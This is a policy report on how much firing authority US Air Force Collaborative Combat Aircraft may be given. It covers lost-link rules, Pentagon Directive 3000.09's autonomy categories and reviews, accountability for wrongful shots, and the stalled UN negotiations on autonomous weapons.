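The Air Force has not said publicly which responses its CCA use when they lose contact. Major Greg Search, a test pilot and the first person in the Air Force to operate a CCA, wrote that traditional aircraft take fixed, approved actions in that situation, but that AI agents may not follow a script. Search (2026), in *A Rulebook for Surprises*, wants operators to judge an agent's surprising behaviour on its merits instead of assuming a fault.

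That advice works best while the aircraft has a working link. On one test flight, Search saw the aircraft make an inappropriate turn and ordered it onto a preplanned heading. Nobody could have made that correction without a link, which is a good reason to give the software less freedom when it is out of contact. But an enemy may learn to exploit a completely fixed response, so planners might vary the waiting area and the route home between sorties.

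Weapons need a stricter rule. The Air Force has not explained what happens if the link fails after a human operator has authorised a shot. Cancelling the authorisation might waste a good shot, but if the CCA keeps it, nobody can withdraw it when new information arrives.

The danger grows if the CCA also loses track of its target. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second can be anywhere within 5 kilometres of its last known position after 20 seconds. If the radar then finds one aircraft in that area, it may not be the one that the pilot approved. The Air Force could let a permission remain valid for only a few seconds after the link is lost, and only while the CCA tracks the same target without a break. Even then, a pilot who realised that the target was friendly could not stop the shot while the link was down.

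### Resilience and intrusion

Common control could reduce the time a CCA spends out of contact. If each controller has a working link 80 percent of the time, a CCA with one controller is out of contact 20 percent of the time. With three controllers whose links fail independently, that falls to 0.8 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because a jammer close to the CCA could block all three links at once.

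More controllers also give an intruder more targets. If each station has a chance q of losing a working key to an enemy in a year, the chance that at least one of N stations does so is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If each station had a 1 in 1,000 chance of having its key stolen, 200 stations would have an 18 percent chance of at least one theft. If every CCA accepted orders from every station, one stolen key could endanger the whole fleet.

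The Air Force could cut the risk to any one CCA to about 0.5 percent by approving only five stations for each sortie. But if all five were destroyed or jammed, a nearby pilot not on the list could not take over. The services therefore cannot get the full resilience of common control without accepting some of the extra risk.

The U.S. Air Force's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026) includes the complete message definitions, so an enemy can learn how to write an order. Knowing the format should not be enough to take over a CCA, because the aircraft can reject any message without a valid key. The aircraft also needs to reject recordings of genuine orders, for example by checking a time or serial number in each message. The common message standards leave much of this protection to others. NATO refers users who need encryption to separate working groups, and UCI's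 users choose their own means of transmission.

Portable control kits add to the problem because a laptop at a forward airstrip is easier to steal than the equipment in a control room. The Air Force could cancel a stolen kit's key, but the cancellation might not reach a CCA that was being jammed. Keys that expired after each sortie would limit the damage, though someone would have to deliver new ones to every base.

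Passing control around can also make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake. Air Combat Command wants CCA to operate within the command structures and legal frameworks that govern other weapons, according to TWZ's *YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test*. Search wrote that the command had drafted three volumes of CCA operating manuals, but he still wants guidance that defines operators' responsibility as conditions change.

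Suppose a ground operator orders a patrol, an F-22 pilot takes control, and ten seconds later the CCA cuts across another fighter's path. The log would show that the pilot had control, but the pilot may not have had time to notice the problem. The manuals could state that the ground operator remains responsible for existing orders until the pilot has confirmed or replaced them. The pilot would then need to see those orders clearly before accepting control, which would slow each handover.

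## What Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons requires

Pentagon policy limits how much of a firing decision the pilot or ground operator controlling a CCA can leave to the aircraft. The policy, Directive 3000.09, binds the armed forces, but the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. It classifies weapons by whether a person or software selects the targets. If software does, senior officials usually have to approve the weapon before a service develops it and again before anyone uses it in operations.

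### Whether the 2023 version still applies

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. The latest public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, it added a flow chart and a working group to help programmes through the approvals, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline set by the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) fell on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. It may have missed the deadline or issued an update without releasing it. Congress should know if the directive has changed, because section 251 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon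 to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change.

The update could loosen or tighten the rules. In his memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", which suggests shorter reviews. The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning people can monitor it and take corrective action. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned that a hurried rewrite could weaken safeguards against friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

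### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", a gap that the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also notes.

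The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve every shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and it sets out how officials may approve such a weapon. Officials have nonetheless suggested that the directive requires a person to approve each shot. In June 2026 a Defense Department official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

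People can therefore exercise their judgement before the weapon finds a target, without having to approve each shot. For example, a commander might activate a weapon in one stretch of airspace for ten minutes, knowing what it can recognise and who else is flying there.

The directive does restrict that earlier decision. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input. Its display must clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs, and the operator needs clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

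The Air Force said in July 2026 that CCA will not use weapons autonomously, which is a stricter position than the directive's. The service could drop that position without violating Pentagon policy, as long as it obtained any approvals the directive requires.

### The three categories

| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Once activated, it is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected |
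| Autonomous | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | An autonomous weapon designed so that operators can intervene and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage |

Supervised weapons are a kind of autonomous weapon. A CCA that chose its own targets would still be autonomous if a pilot were watching and could cancel the attack. Just Security, which publishes analysis of national security law, pointed out in July 2026 that people routinely conflate the two terms.

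How the aircraft flies does not affect its category, and the directive doesn't apply to unarmed aircraft. The directive therefore wouldn't limit the autonomy of a CCA carrying only cameras.

A "specific target group" must be a discrete set, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A type of target, such as every aircraft of one model, does not qualify. The operator must be a person, either on the ground or in a cockpit. If one CCA assigned another a target that no person had selected, the second aircraft's shot would not be semi-autonomous.

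The AIM-120 missile guides itself with its own radar in the last part of its flight, when it could in principle lock on to the wrong aircraft. The directive still counts such missiles as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximise the chance that only selected targets are within the seeker's view when it switches on. If a seeker switches on 15 kilometres from the target and can see 10 degrees to either side, it covers a circle about 5.3 kilometres across at the target's distance. A friendly fighter two kilometres from the target would be inside that circle, so the tactics should normally rule out the shot.

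### The senior reviews

An autonomous weapon normally needs two rounds of approval, and all three officials in each round have to agree.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
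| Human judgement | The design allows people to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the controls, tactics and training allow it |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
| Safety | The design and planned use take account of risks to non-targets | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
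| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

For most programmes, formal development begins after the preliminary design review. CCA almost certainly passed that point before the June 2026 production contracts. If the Air Force intended at that time to give the aircraft an autonomous weapons mode, it should already have the first approval.

Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use. The definition excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so neither the missile shots over the Mojave Desert nor the Emerald Flag exercise required the second approval.

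### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

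The first exemption would cover a CCA that fired only at targets chosen by people. But a single autonomous mode would bring the whole weapon system under review, even if pilots rarely used it.

The defensive exemptions could matter a great deal in air combat. If an enemy fired four missiles at an F-22, a nearby CCA might shoot at them without asking the pilot about each one. This would probably fit the second exemption if the pilot could stop the CCA, because that exemption includes defence by networked weapons away from the crewed aircraft. Under the third exemption, the CCA could protect itself or another CCA. The Air Force has more freedom under the text to defend drones than crewed aircraft, because the third exemption is not limited to "local" defence or to time-critical or saturation attacks, as the second is.

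Both defensive exemptions cover only "materiel" targets. A missile is clearly materiel, but the directive leaves the definition to the Pentagon's dictionary and does not specify whether a crewed fighter counts. On a broad reading of the term, a CCA could shoot down the aircraft that launched the missile without any senior review of that mode.

It is also unclear how much time a supervisor needs. The directive requires that the supervisor be able to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, but it sets no minimum time. If a CCA fires two seconds after choosing a target, and nobody can call off the missile, the pilot has two seconds to object.

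The directive requires the Pentagon's acquisition chief to ensure that programmes document any decision that a system is exempt, before development and again before fielding. If the Air Force considers CCA semi-autonomous, there should be a document recording that conclusion.

If there is an urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews at the request of any of the officials who conduct them. A waiver does not remove the separate requirements to test the weapon and review its legality. The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish a waiver or give it an expiry date. No waiver for CCA is publicly known.

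### Testing duties

The testing rules apply to semi-autonomous weapons too, so a CCA that does not need senior review still has to meet them. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy and look for unexpected behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it using new data.

After the first operational tests, engineers must check that later changes to the system have not weakened critical safety features. They should use automated tools where feasible. They must also identify any new "operating state" the system can be in, and the Pentagon's test director can order further tests of that state.

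A change in how the system moves between states may require operational tests of the whole weapon. For a CCA, the most important example would be an update, perhaps only a few lines of code, that let it go from tracking a target to releasing a missile without waiting for permission.

These rules give a large role to the test office whose staff Hegseth halved in 2025. The Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

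### Four ways a CCA could fire

| Case | Category | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot picks a target and orders the shot | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The pilot approves a target that the software proposes | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The pilot authorises attacks on any hostile aircraft in an area | Autonomous | Yes, unless a defensive exemption applies |
| The link fails after the pilot approves one target | Semi-autonomous, while the CCA attacks only that target | No |

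The clearest case is when the pilot picks the target. The software can then fly to the launch point and decide when to release the missile, because the directive allows semi-autonomous weapons to choose the "timing of when to fire".

The Pentagon directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly allows software to identify potential targets and bring them to an operator's attention, provided the operator keeps control of the selection. But the directive does not specify how carefully the operator must check, so a pilot who taps "approve" after one second appears to have selected the target just as much as one who studies the evidence for 30 seconds. The directive also requires clear displays and training, which should discourage careless approval but do not forbid it.

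If the pilot authorised the CCA to attack any hostile aircraft in an area, the software would select the individual targets. The CCA would be operator-supervised if the pilot could cancel each attack in time, but an offensive mission would still require senior review.

Whether an attack is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on the wording of the order. "Attack the four aircraft now approaching from the north" makes it semi-autonomous because the order identifies a particular group, while "Attack anything that comes from the north in the next ten minutes" makes it autonomous. The first order becomes harder to classify if two of the four aircraft turn away, three others arrive and the radar cannot distinguish the original aircraft from the new ones. The directive does not specify how closely a group must match the one the operator selected.

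The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does not require an operator to stay in contact after selecting a target. If the link failed, a CCA that kept tracking the approved aircraft and fired at it would therefore still be semi-autonomous, even though nobody could cancel the shot.

If the CCA lost the target and then found an aircraft nearby, its software would have to determine whether it was the target. The directive would allow the shot if the identification were reliable, but it sets no standard of reliability. A CCA without a link cannot obtain more operator input, so it would have to end any engagement that it could not complete as intended. The directive does not specify how long an approval lasts, so the software or the operating manuals must set that limit.

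A lost link causes a different problem for a supervised autonomous CCA. A CCA counts as supervised if designers gave operators the ability to intervene, and jamming takes that ability away. The directive lists jamming as a cause of failure and requires designers to minimise the consequences of such failures. It does not specify whether the CCA must stop firing when supervision ends, or whether it keeps its exemption.

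### Software updates and changes of vendor

A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved version "so as to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved". It must be approved before development and again before fielding.

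That rule would not apply to a CCA that had always been semi-autonomous, because there would be no earlier approval to exceed. The Air Force could replace all of the aircraft's mission autonomy software without a senior review, as long as neither the old nor the new software had an autonomous weapons mode. It would still have to test the new software.

An update that added such a mode would need both reviews. It can be difficult to tell whether an update has added one, because the exemption depends on how the military intends a weapon to operate. A vendor might deliver software that could fire without permission but with that function switched off, and the directive does not specify whether a disabled function counts as a mode. But it forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon outside its exemption without approval, so a squadron could not lawfully switch the function on by itself.

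If the Air Force did win approval for an autonomous CCA, it would become harder to tell which software updates need a new review. A fix to the software's fuel measurement clearly would not. A retrained network that recognised enemy aircraft differently might. An update to defeat a new jammer would respond to a change in enemy countermeasures, which is on the directive's list of changes that can require a new review. The updates pilots need most urgently could therefore be the most likely to trigger one. The directive also requires evidence that engineers can correct faults quickly, but it sets no deadline for the officials who approve the corrections.

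Replacing Hivemind with Sidekick would change most of the algorithms. The need for a new review would depend on how officials had written the first approval. If they had approved one vendor's product, the approval would almost certainly not cover a competitor's. They could instead approve any software that passed a stated set of tests, which would suit the Air Force's plan to switch vendors. But they would then be approving software they had never examined and that might not yet exist.

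The directive's list of changes does not mention moving the same software from one jet to the other, so officials could treat the FQ-42A and FQ-44A as versions of one weapon or as two weapons that each need approval. A service can ask the directive's working group for advice in such cases.

Trump's memorandum also restricts updates. It directs national security agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor would need that approval before sending new tactics to CCA automatically.

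### CCA's official category

The Air Force does not appear to have announced which category it has assigned to CCA under the directive. It often calls the aircraft "semi-autonomous", but the term usually refers to how they fly. The July 2026 statement is better evidence of the category, because a weapon that always waits for a person to decide on its release will normally be semi-autonomous under the directive. If every mode the Air Force intends to use works this way, CCA need no senior review.

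No senior review of CCA is publicly known, but that is only weak evidence that none has taken place. Pentagon officials have repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons go through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In June 2026, the outlet still described the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming about the reviews.

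Buying mission autonomy separately also raises the question of what counts as the weapon. The directive applies only to weapon systems. Mission autonomy software would fall under it as part of an armed CCA, even if a vendor argued that the software was only a component. That argument would be stronger for a program at a command post that chose targets and sent them to several kinds of aircraft. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover such software explicitly.

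### What Congress requires

Federal law adds reporting duties but does not require a person to make the decision to fire. The Pentagon must report changes to the directive, and section 1066 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 also requires annual reports to Congress through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Those annual reports would probably not cover a CCA that the Pentagon considered semi-autonomous.

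In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included much stronger rules in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The draft would write the existing review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by rewriting the directive. It would also require a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it that month.

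The draft would require that operators be able to supervise the weapon and intervene, and that a fail-safe allow manual control. A fighter pilot cannot fly a CCA by hand, so the Air Force would need to establish whether commands from a tablet count as manual control. The draft would also require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, so vendors would have to record more than the A-GRA messages.

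## Three views on delegating the decision to fire

Current Pentagon policy allows senior officials to approve a CCA that chooses its own targets, but the Air Force says a person will decide on every shot. Some American officials have doubted that the military could keep such a rule in a war against a capable enemy. The Red Cross, human rights groups and many governments want a treaty to limit what any air force can delegate to machines.

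### A human decision for every shot

In 2022, Air Force officials promised that humans would approve weapon launches, according to DefenseScoop's *How the Air Force plans to authorize robotic wingmen to attack targets*. Two years later, General David Allvin, then chief of staff, argued that an air force of drones choosing their own targets would not serve the country's interests. He preferred teams of humans and machines, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Leaders See ‘Human-Machine Teams’—Not Robots—as Future of Airpower* reported.

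Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* reports that panel speakers described a stricter rule, under which operators also confirm that the target is hostile. The Air Force's July 2026 statement covers only weapon release, so it would still let software identify the target, which is the slower task.

The best reason to keep a person in the decision is that the person may know something the CCA's sensors cannot detect. A pilot might have heard over the radio that a damaged friendly jet was returning without a working transponder, or that a ceasefire had begun. Human approval also limits the damage from a software flaw. If the software mistakes one type of friendly aircraft for an enemy, a pilot who notices the first error can refuse the next shot, whereas several CCA firing on their own could repeat the error within seconds.

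The promise may not be permanent. DefenseScoop's report applied it to the "initial iteration" of the aircraft, and The War Zone's *Coders in fighter squadrons likely coming as drone revolution looms* reported that humans would stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future".

### Delegation within limits

Frank Kendall came close to supporting delegation while he was Air Force secretary. He told The New York Times in 2023 that letting machines make individual decisions could be the difference between winning and losing. Kendall, a former human rights lawyer, also told Breaking Defense in 2024 that any weapon the service used had to be "consistent with the laws of armed conflict".

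The most practical argument for delegating the decision is that jamming can cut the link between the pilot and the CCA. A CCA that finds an enemy fighter just after losing its link has no permission to fire, so the enemy has effectively disarmed it. To prevent this, a pilot could give a limited order in advance, such as "fire up to two missiles at fighters of these types, inside this area, in the next five minutes".

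The US government also argued, in a working paper of 4 November 2026, that appropriate use of autonomous functions can reduce the risks to civilians (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). It had made a similar case in 2018 in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*. These papers defend autonomy in weapons generally and do not propose that CCA should fire without approval. One humanitarian argument that does fit CCA well is that an aircraft with no crew to protect can wait longer for a clear identification.

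### Binding international limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target people directly. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) proposes limits on targets, duration, area and scale for all others. Armed forces could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects were present, and people would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off.

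Edwards reported that Human Rights Watch also wants a ban on weapons that target people or operate without "meaningful human control". In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the group warned that inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed to new military technology.

The ICRC's proposals restrict autonomous air combat less than the word "ban" suggests. The ICRC classes fighter jets as military objectives by nature, meaning that their military role doesn't depend on how they are being used. The table applies the three positions to some possible orders.

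| Order to the CCA | The Air Force's stated rule | Delegation within limits | The ICRC's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack this particular aircraft | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed; not an autonomous weapon |
| Attack any enemy fighter in this area for five minutes, under supervision | Forbidden | Allowed if tests support it | Possibly allowed, if no civilians are present and the software is predictable |
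| The same order with the link jammed | Forbidden | Allowed if tests support it | Probably forbidden, because nobody can intervene |
| Attack any truck on this road | Forbidden | Much harder to justify | Almost certainly forbidden |

Advocates of delegation therefore disagree most sharply with the ICRC over jamming. Jamming is their main reason for letting the aircraft fire alone, but it also removes the supervision that the ICRC would require.

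The ban on unpredictable weapons could also affect CCA. The ICRC argues that using software too opaque for its user to predict amounts to firing blindly. It is most concerned about software that keeps learning after activation. But even a frozen neural network can give surprising results in unfamiliar conditions, so a treaty would need a test for whether a weapon is predictable enough.

### Approval under time pressure

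Two accidents with the Patriot, an American ground-based air defence system, show how little a human role in the decision to fire can achieve. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado as it returned to Kuwait, killing both airmen. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, so the crew believed they were under attack. The Tornado did not answer the Patriot's identification signals, probably because of a fault, and the crew had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

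On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system was tracking a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander ordered the launchers readied but gave no order to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, readying the launchers was enough to start the engagement.

A person approved the shot at the Tornado, but did so based on the software's mistake. In the second case, people supervised the system but did not understand what their order would do. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that its crews had been trained to trust the software.

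The lesson only partly applies to CCA. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought they were about to die, whereas a pilot approving a CCA's shot will often be in less immediate danger and could let the target go. But an F-22 pilot also has a jet to fly, while the Patriot crew had only one job. A pilot who saw only a red symbol would depend on the software as much as the Patriot crew did.

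This suggests that the pilot's approval counts as judgement only if the pilot has evidence independent of the software's label, enough time to consider it and a realistic option to refuse. The Air Force could meet the first condition by showing the pilot data from the F-22's own sensors beside the CCA's conclusion. None of this proves that the pilot should be removed from the decision.

### Whether machines identify aircraft well enough

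Human judgment about when to fire is not a very high standard for software to beat. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots looked at two US Army Black Hawk helicopters from close range over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot both down, killing 26 people.

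These incidents are good evidence for automating part of the identification, since misremembering the airliner's altitude is an error software would not have made. They are weaker evidence for removing the human decision, because software makes different mistakes, such as the Patriot's false missile track, an error no person looking at the sky would have made.

Even a very low error rate can also produce several mistakes when a system tracks many aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 2003 campaign. If, hypothetically, 25 Patriot batteries had tracked each one, the system would have had about a million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. An error rate of one in half a million would produce about two such mistakes. The Defense Science Board made the same point about the volume of traffic.

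A CCA has some advantages over a Patriot battery. It can fly closer to the target, view it from another angle and compare data with other aircraft. But it operates among friendly fighters, so if it makes a mistake, it is more likely to hit one. The Air Force has published no figures on how accurately CCA software identifies aircraft, so nobody outside the programme can judge whether the software is ready to choose targets.

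### What a rival's choices change

If China let its drones fire without human approval, American pilots who stopped to approve each shot might lose engagements they would otherwise win. Little public evidence shows how much firing authority China intends to give its combat drones. Even if China delegated every decision to fire, that alone would not make American software good enough to be given the same authority.

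Suppose that each correct shot is worth B, each wrongful one costs C, and a share w of the software's shots would be wrongful. When the alternative is not to fire at all, delegation pays only if

w < B / (B + C)

If commanders consider shooting down a friendly jet or an airliner 50 times as bad as letting an enemy escape, fewer than 1 shot in 51, about 2 percent, can be at the wrong target. A faster rival might double the value of each correct shot, which would raise the limit to about 4 percent. In the earlier invented example, more than a quarter of the software's "hostile" labels were wrong, so the software would exceed both limits. The calculation leaves out the law, which forbids some attacks whatever the military gain.

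The Air Force has other ways to respond to a faster enemy. It could automate more of the work before the final approval, give each CCA several possible controllers, or let an approval for one identified target remain valid for a few seconds after the link fails.

Fear of a rival can also be an argument for a treaty against delegation, since each side might delegate only because it expects the other to. The ICRC cites the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as an example of governments prohibiting a weapon before it spread. But a treaty against delegation would be hard to enforce. Doctors can examine the injuries from a blinding laser, whereas the wreckage of a fighter looks the same whether a pilot or a program chose to shoot it down. An inspector would need the attacker's logs or software, which no air force would readily hand over.

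### Whether air combat is an easier case

There are fewer civilians in the air than on the ground, and a fighter jet is easier to tell from an airliner than a soldiers' truck is from a farmer's. The ICRC's reasoning supports this distinction between air and ground targets. A civilian truck becomes a lawful target when soldiers requisition it and may stop being one when they return it, but an enemy fighter's status rarely changes during a flight. The CCA's known armament also limits the problem for now. Both aircraft carried the air-to-air AIM-120 missile in early tests, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*.

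The obvious difficulty is the risk of shooting down an airliner. A Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people. A missile fired from eastern Ukraine brought down another in 2014, killing 298, and Iranian air defences shot one down near Tehran in 2020, killing 176. People were involved in all three decisions, so the cases are evidence of the danger to civilians, not of how software would perform. In the Iranian case, airliners were still taking off from Tehran hours after Iran had fired missiles at American bases. The risk in a Pacific war might likewise be greatest at the start, before airlines had rerouted their flights.

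The longer an order lasts, the more civilian air traffic a commander has to consider. The ICRC argues that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must check in advance that every strike it might make would be lawful, throughout the area and the whole period. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second covers 150 kilometres in ten minutes, so a commander who authorised attacks for ten minutes would need to know about airliners up to 150 kilometres outside the area. For a two-minute order, the distance would be 30 kilometres.

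Identifying the type of aircraft doesn't always distinguish a military aircraft from an airliner either. The US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft is a modified Boeing 737, and several countries' tankers are based on airliners. The Air Force could exclude all large aircraft from any delegated order and require a pilot's approval to fire on them. That would protect most airliners, though it would also protect some valuable enemy aircraft.

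Friendly aircraft are the bigger problem for the air-to-air argument. Some friendly fighters near a CCA will have damaged transponders or radios. In the Patriot and Black Hawk accidents, American forces shot down three of their own aircraft and an allied Tornado. Air combat makes it easier to avoid harming civilians, but it may be no easier to avoid friendly fire.

Strike missions would weaken the argument further. Like a fighter jet, a fixed military radar is a military objective by nature. Whether a bridge, a warehouse or a truck is a military objective depends on context, and civilians may be nearby. Success in air combat would be poor evidence for delegating attacks on those targets, even if the same mission software flew the aircraft.

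### Who answers for a wrongful attack

The ICRC holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that decision. Human Rights Watch has warned that autonomous weapons could create gaps in accountability. If a CCA independently chose an airliner as its target, the pilot could blame the software for the choice, and the vendor could blame the pilot for activating the software.

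A human decision does not guarantee that someone will answer for a mistake. The US Navy disciplined nobody for shooting down the Iranian airliner. A court-martial acquitted the only officer tried over the shootdown of the Black Hawks. War crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness, so honest mistakes rarely qualify. Friendly fire is normally a matter for military discipline. The state can still owe compensation, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families of the airliner's victims.

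Suing the software company would be difficult. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the US government and companies that had helped build the Vincennes's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both because they arose from combat. American law can also protect a contractor that follows reasonably precise government specifications and warns of dangers it knows about. That defence may not fit mission autonomy well, because A-GRA specifies the messages and leaves the tactics to the vendor, but the combat exception could still protect the vendor.

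Buying the software separately adds organisations to any dispute, and frequent updates make it harder to reconstruct what happened. The table lists some possible causes of a wrongful shot.

| Cause | Who might have to answer | Evidence an investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot approved without checking | The pilot, or the commander who assigned too many CCA | What the display showed, and for how long |
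| The software mislabelled the target | The vendor and the officials who accepted its tests | Sensor data and the exact version of the software |
| The radar gave a false position | The radar's supplier or the aircraft maker | Raw radar data and message times |
| Two programs read a message differently | The Air Force, as owner of A-GRA, or either company | The message as each program interpreted it |
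| An update introduced a fault | The vendor and the official who approved it | Both versions and their test results |

An investigator needs to rerun the software version that was running during the accident on the recorded sensor data, since the current version may behave differently. Contracts could require vendors to preserve every released version, including the trained neural networks, and to give investigators access after an accident. They could also require vendors to report known weaknesses before each update, and name an independent body to lead the inquiry so that neither the vendor nor the aircraft maker controls the evidence.

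The record should be kept outside the vendor's software, which might be the part that failed. If a CCA is destroyed, its log is lost too, so the aircraft could send a short summary with each request to fire, including the software version and the reasons for the identification, and the controller's station would keep a copy. If the aircraft fired on its own while jammed, the only record would be on board until it landed, which would make the most contested shots the hardest to investigate.

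Good logs can show who did what, but someone still has to decide beforehand what each person is responsible for. When an order delegates the decision to fire, the commander who set its limits could answer for the area, duration and permitted targets, and the officials who certified the software could answer for the evidence that it would stay within those limits. Requiring a pilot to approve each shot makes it easier to assign responsibility for the final decision, but it may also make the pilot an easy person to blame for a failure that began in the software.

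### Where the United Nations negotiations stand

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus. In 2023 its members asked an expert group to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons without deciding whether it would be binding, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). More than 70 states now consider the resulting text a basis for negotiations.

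The United States has opposed treaty negotiations for years. In 2023 the State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to begin them, and the United States promoted voluntary principles instead. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, a senior diplomat told Le Poidevin (2026) that the US position had hardened during 2026. At the September session, the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions to the draft. India and Turkey also preferred guidelines to a treaty.

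For the November review conference, the United States proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. It argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and that governments can update voluntary rules faster than a treaty as technology changes. The second argument is fair for technical details, but governments can also abandon voluntary rules more easily in a war.

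The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that members gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Jurist blamed opposition from major powers including the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, named Russia as the country that blocked formal negotiations. The Swiss government called the result a significant step forward, but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

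Estimates of support for a treaty vary even when they come from the same campaign group, Stop Killer Robots. It counted 98 states at the conference that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, but has also put worldwide support at 130. The larger figure exceeds the convention's membership, so it must include states that have no vote there. Either number would be a majority, but the consensus rule lets a single opposing state block a treaty.

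New international rules are therefore unlikely to bind the United States before the Air Force chooses its primary software provider in 2027. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which the United States never joined. Such a treaty could still restrict allies that buy CCA or fly alongside them. The Netherlands, whose air force observed the CCA trials at Creech in July 2026, has chaired the expert group's work on the draft since 2024.
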